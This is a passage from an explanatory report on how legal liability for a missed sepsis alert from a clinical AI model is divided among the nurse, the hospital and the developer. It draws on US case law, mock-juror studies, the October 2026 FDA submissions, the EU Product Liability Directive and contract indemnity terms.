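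Such claims can still get to a jury. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a case against a record-system vendor over the design of an ordering screen. A patient had suffered brain damage after surgery, and the family said the screen's design had prevented the continuous oxygen monitoring that the surgeon wanted.

Independent validation can supply evidence that a developer overstated its model's accuracy, as the Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model did. Once such a study is public, it also strengthens the claim against a hospital that keeps using the model, because the hospital can no longer say it had no reason to doubt the developer.

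Federal review can protect a developer from these claims. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval, but in 1996 it had allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route. It is not settled how far the special controls for sepsis software would block a claim. A developer has no such protection for a model that FDA never reviewed.

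Many families would never get to court over a model's error. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, published by the nurses' malpractice insurance provider NSO, lists a patient's chances of redress as a factor in a tool's legal risk. These depend on how easily the patient could prove negligence and causation, and whether the patient's characteristics make the case attractive to a lawyer. US lawyers usually take these cases for a share of the award, which tends to be smaller for a retired woman because she has no lost earnings to claim.

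### Why the clinician tends to get the blame

Almost every rule on clinical AI leaves the final decision to a clinician, so a developer can argue that it supplied information and a professional decided what to do. In the US, the "learned intermediary" doctrine often supports this defense. It requires a manufacturer to warn the clinician about a product's risks and makes the clinician responsible for protecting the patient. With a hospital-wide model, the warnings probably went to a committee and never reached the nurses who use the model at night.

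The nurse in the example did not choose the model or its threshold. She could not have known that it misses more cases on surgical wards unless someone told her, and it gave no output for her to override. The developer and the hospital could have found the weakness by testing. But she is the easiest person to sue, because her decision is in the chart and any experienced nurse can testify about it, while a claim against the developer needs statisticians and a dispute over trade secrets.

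There is a case for holding the clinician responsible anyway, because she could see that the patient was confused and the model did not have that information. It seems fair to blame her for ignoring signs at the bedside, but much less fair to blame her for relying on the absence of an alert when the hospital had given her no reason to doubt it. A court could distinguish the two by asking what the hospital had told its staff about the cases the model misses.

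Medical boards understandably focus on the individual doctor, since they have no power over software companies. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license doctors, said in 2024 that a physician who uses AI remains responsible for the care and should be able to explain a decision to follow or depart from its advice. But the guidance assumes that the doctor chose to use a tool and got an answer from it. This assumption fits poorly when a model runs on every patient and produces no alert for the one being treated.

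An older AMA policy fits that situation better. Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice* reports that the association wanted anyone who mandates the use of AI to carry all applicable liability, and developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. The first part would go too far in the example, since it could excuse a nurse who ignored obvious signs of illness.

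### How mock jurors judge

Most malpractice claims never reach a verdict, but lawyers' expectations of how a jury would decide affect the settlements they accept. Researchers have tested those expectations by presenting hypothetical cases to members of the public.

In a 2025 experiment, more than 1,300 people considered two lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One patient had a brain bleed and the other had an abnormality in the chest. Participants were randomly assigned to hear nothing about AI or one of four versions that included it. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the share who sided with the patient:

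| What participants heard | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too, and how often it is wrong when it finds nothing | 34.0% | 56.4% |

The missed sepsis case resembles the one in the second row. The software's agreement made participants more forgiving of the radiologist's error, but at least half still blamed the radiologist.

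The figure in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of patients the software cleared who have the condition. In the earlier example with 5% prevalence, it is 100 of 8,650, or about 1.2%. Participants may have concluded from such a figure that the case was hard. A hospital can use this defense only if it has looked for missed cases, which gives it a reason to audit patients without alerts.

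The first row is the worrying one for clinical practice. A doctor who wrongly dismisses a sepsis alert is likely to be judged harshly, even if four in five alerts are false. Doctors are then safest from blame if they treat nearly everyone the model flags, but this leads to unnecessary antibiotics and leaves the model without real oversight.

An older experiment had similar results. Tobia and colleagues gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended a drug dose, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed, according to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*. Participants rated whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Medical Xpress' *Potential jurors favor artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that participants judged physicians who accepted advice to give standard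 care more favorably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care were no better protected, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

How a hospital organizes the work may also matter. In a March 2026 study, nearly 300 mock jurors in two groups considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). Fewer sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan twice rather than once (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). A ward could copy this by having nurses record their own assessment before they see the score, though nobody has tested that on jurors.

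All three studies used short summaries, but real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other. The directions of the effects are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

### What doctors, hospitals and developers asked for in October 2026

Vaidya reported that provider groups responded to the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI by asking the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. Pennic (2026) reported in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, called for holding manufacturers accountable. ATA Action also wanted the FDA to compare a device with the care a patient would realistically get without it, which in some rural areas is no care at all. That comparison would favor the developer in a lawsuit.

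AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association filed its own recommendations on 19 October. In its December 2025 letter on AI devices in general, the association had suggested that manufacturers do more monitoring for riskier devices, from periodic revalidation up to continuous surveillance. Hospitals have an interest in this because they are left to monitor whatever developers do not.

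The AMA followed in late October with a framework that covers lawsuits as well as regulation. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations distinct responsibilities. The association argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control. The framework is more defensible than the AMA's old policy on mandates because each party would answer for what it could have prevented.

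The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's submission comes closest to a reply from developers. The Chamber's members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, as well as health systems. It wants the FDA to consider whether a person reviews the output before any clinical action, and how qualified that person is. A competent reviewer reduces some risks. But if the FDA asks for less evidence because a clinician will check the output, the clinician gets a less tested product and is blamed when the check fails.

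The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would go further in protecting AI developers. It would shield them from many civil claims when professionals use their products, provided that the developers publish details of how the models work and where they fail. Those details would help a hospital committee but would do little for a nurse on a night shift. Where the shield applied, a patient's family could not sue the company best able to fix the model.

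The FDA cannot settle by itself who is liable for a model's errors. It can require tests, labels and monitoring, and a developer's failure to comply may help a patient in court, but state law mostly determines how damages are divided.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law will soon make it easier to bring claims against developers. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, and it holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that it applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A sepsis model released before then stays under the old rules unless its developer substantially modifies it, and retraining could count as a substantial modification.

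If the woman had been a patient in a member state that has adopted the rules, her family would still have to prove harm, a defect and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a miss within a properly disclosed error rate might not qualify. The Directive helps in other ways:

- Once the family has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer does not, the court presumes a defect.
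- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The developer can rebut each presumption. It cannot reduce what it owes the family by pointing out that the nurse was also careless, so it loses much of the benefit of having a clinician in charge. It may still try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

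National negligence rules still govern claims against the hospital or the nurse. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have given claimants a right to evidence about high-risk systems and created a presumption linking a defendant's fault to the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal probably affects patients less in decision support than in other uses of AI, because the proposal was not meant for cases where software only informed a person who then made the decision.

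Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026) reports that the first state adopted its law around the new year. Only about a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so some will probably miss the deadline.

The delay matters because patients generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. If their country is late, a patient's family would have to use the old law, under which it is less clear that software is a product. CMS's *Transposition Time* (2025) notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive. Great Britain does not have to, and keeps its Consumer Protection Act of 1987.

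### Contracts that shift the risk

The contract between hospital and developer can change how much each finally pays, whatever a court decides. Suppose a US jury awards the family $2 million and finds the hospital 60% and the developer 40% at fault. If the family collects everything from the hospital, the hospital can normally seek $800,000 from the developer. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fee of $300,000, the hospital bears $1.7 million. If the hospital has agreed to cover the developer's losses (to indemnify it), the hospital bears the full $2 million.

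The family can still sue the developer because it is not a party to the contract, but an indemnity clause would make the hospital cover the developer's costs. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's framework singles out such clauses. Individual clinicians can face similar terms when they sign up for a tool themselves. KevinMD's opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) argues that companies should instead offer clear performance claims, a defined intended use and real indemnification.

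NSO advises buyers to bargain for an indemnity from the developer, proof that the developer has enough insurance, help with monitoring, and an agreement that disclaimers in the terms of use do not apply. It calls this a buyer's market, which may be true of start-ups that need their first customers but is much less true of record-system vendors. No hospital will replace its record system over one clause about a sepsis model. An indemnity from a start-up may also be worthless if the company fails before the case ends.

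Liability terms affect safety because they determine who gains from preventing errors. If the hospital pays for all missed cases, the developer has only its reputation to lose, and the hospital often cannot change the model.

### Whether liability rewards testing

In principle, negligence law favors a hospital that tests its models. Records of a silent evaluation, regular monitoring and the reasons for its threshold are good evidence that the hospital took care, and not knowing about a problem is no defense if a reasonable hospital would have found it.

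A hospital's monitoring records can also be the most damaging evidence against it. Suppose monitoring in March shows that a model finds only half of the sepsis cases in patients over 80, and the hospital changes nothing until June. If the model misses an 82-year-old in May, the family has a far stronger claim than a family at a hospital that never checked, where experts would first have to reconstruct the model's accuracy. A hospital's lawyers may therefore prefer not to test, and Owens and colleagues suspected this incentive when they found so little monitoring in their interviews. A more sensible response is to decide before testing who will act on a bad result and how soon.

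US law reduces this fear in two ways. State peer-review laws and the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keep some internal safety analyses out of lawsuits. Courts also generally do not let a claimant use a later repair, such as retraining a model after a death, to prove negligence. But the protection for safety analyses can also keep families from learning about a known fault that harmed them.

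The EU's Product Liability Directive pushes developers to disclose their test results, because a court may presume that a product was defective if its developer withholds them. A developer that never ran the tests is hardly safer, because it has probably broken the device rules. A hospital faces no such presumption in a negligence claim, and the EU's AI Act will require it to keep a model's logs for only six months. Patients usually have years to sue, so the logs may be gone before a patient or family finds a lawyer.
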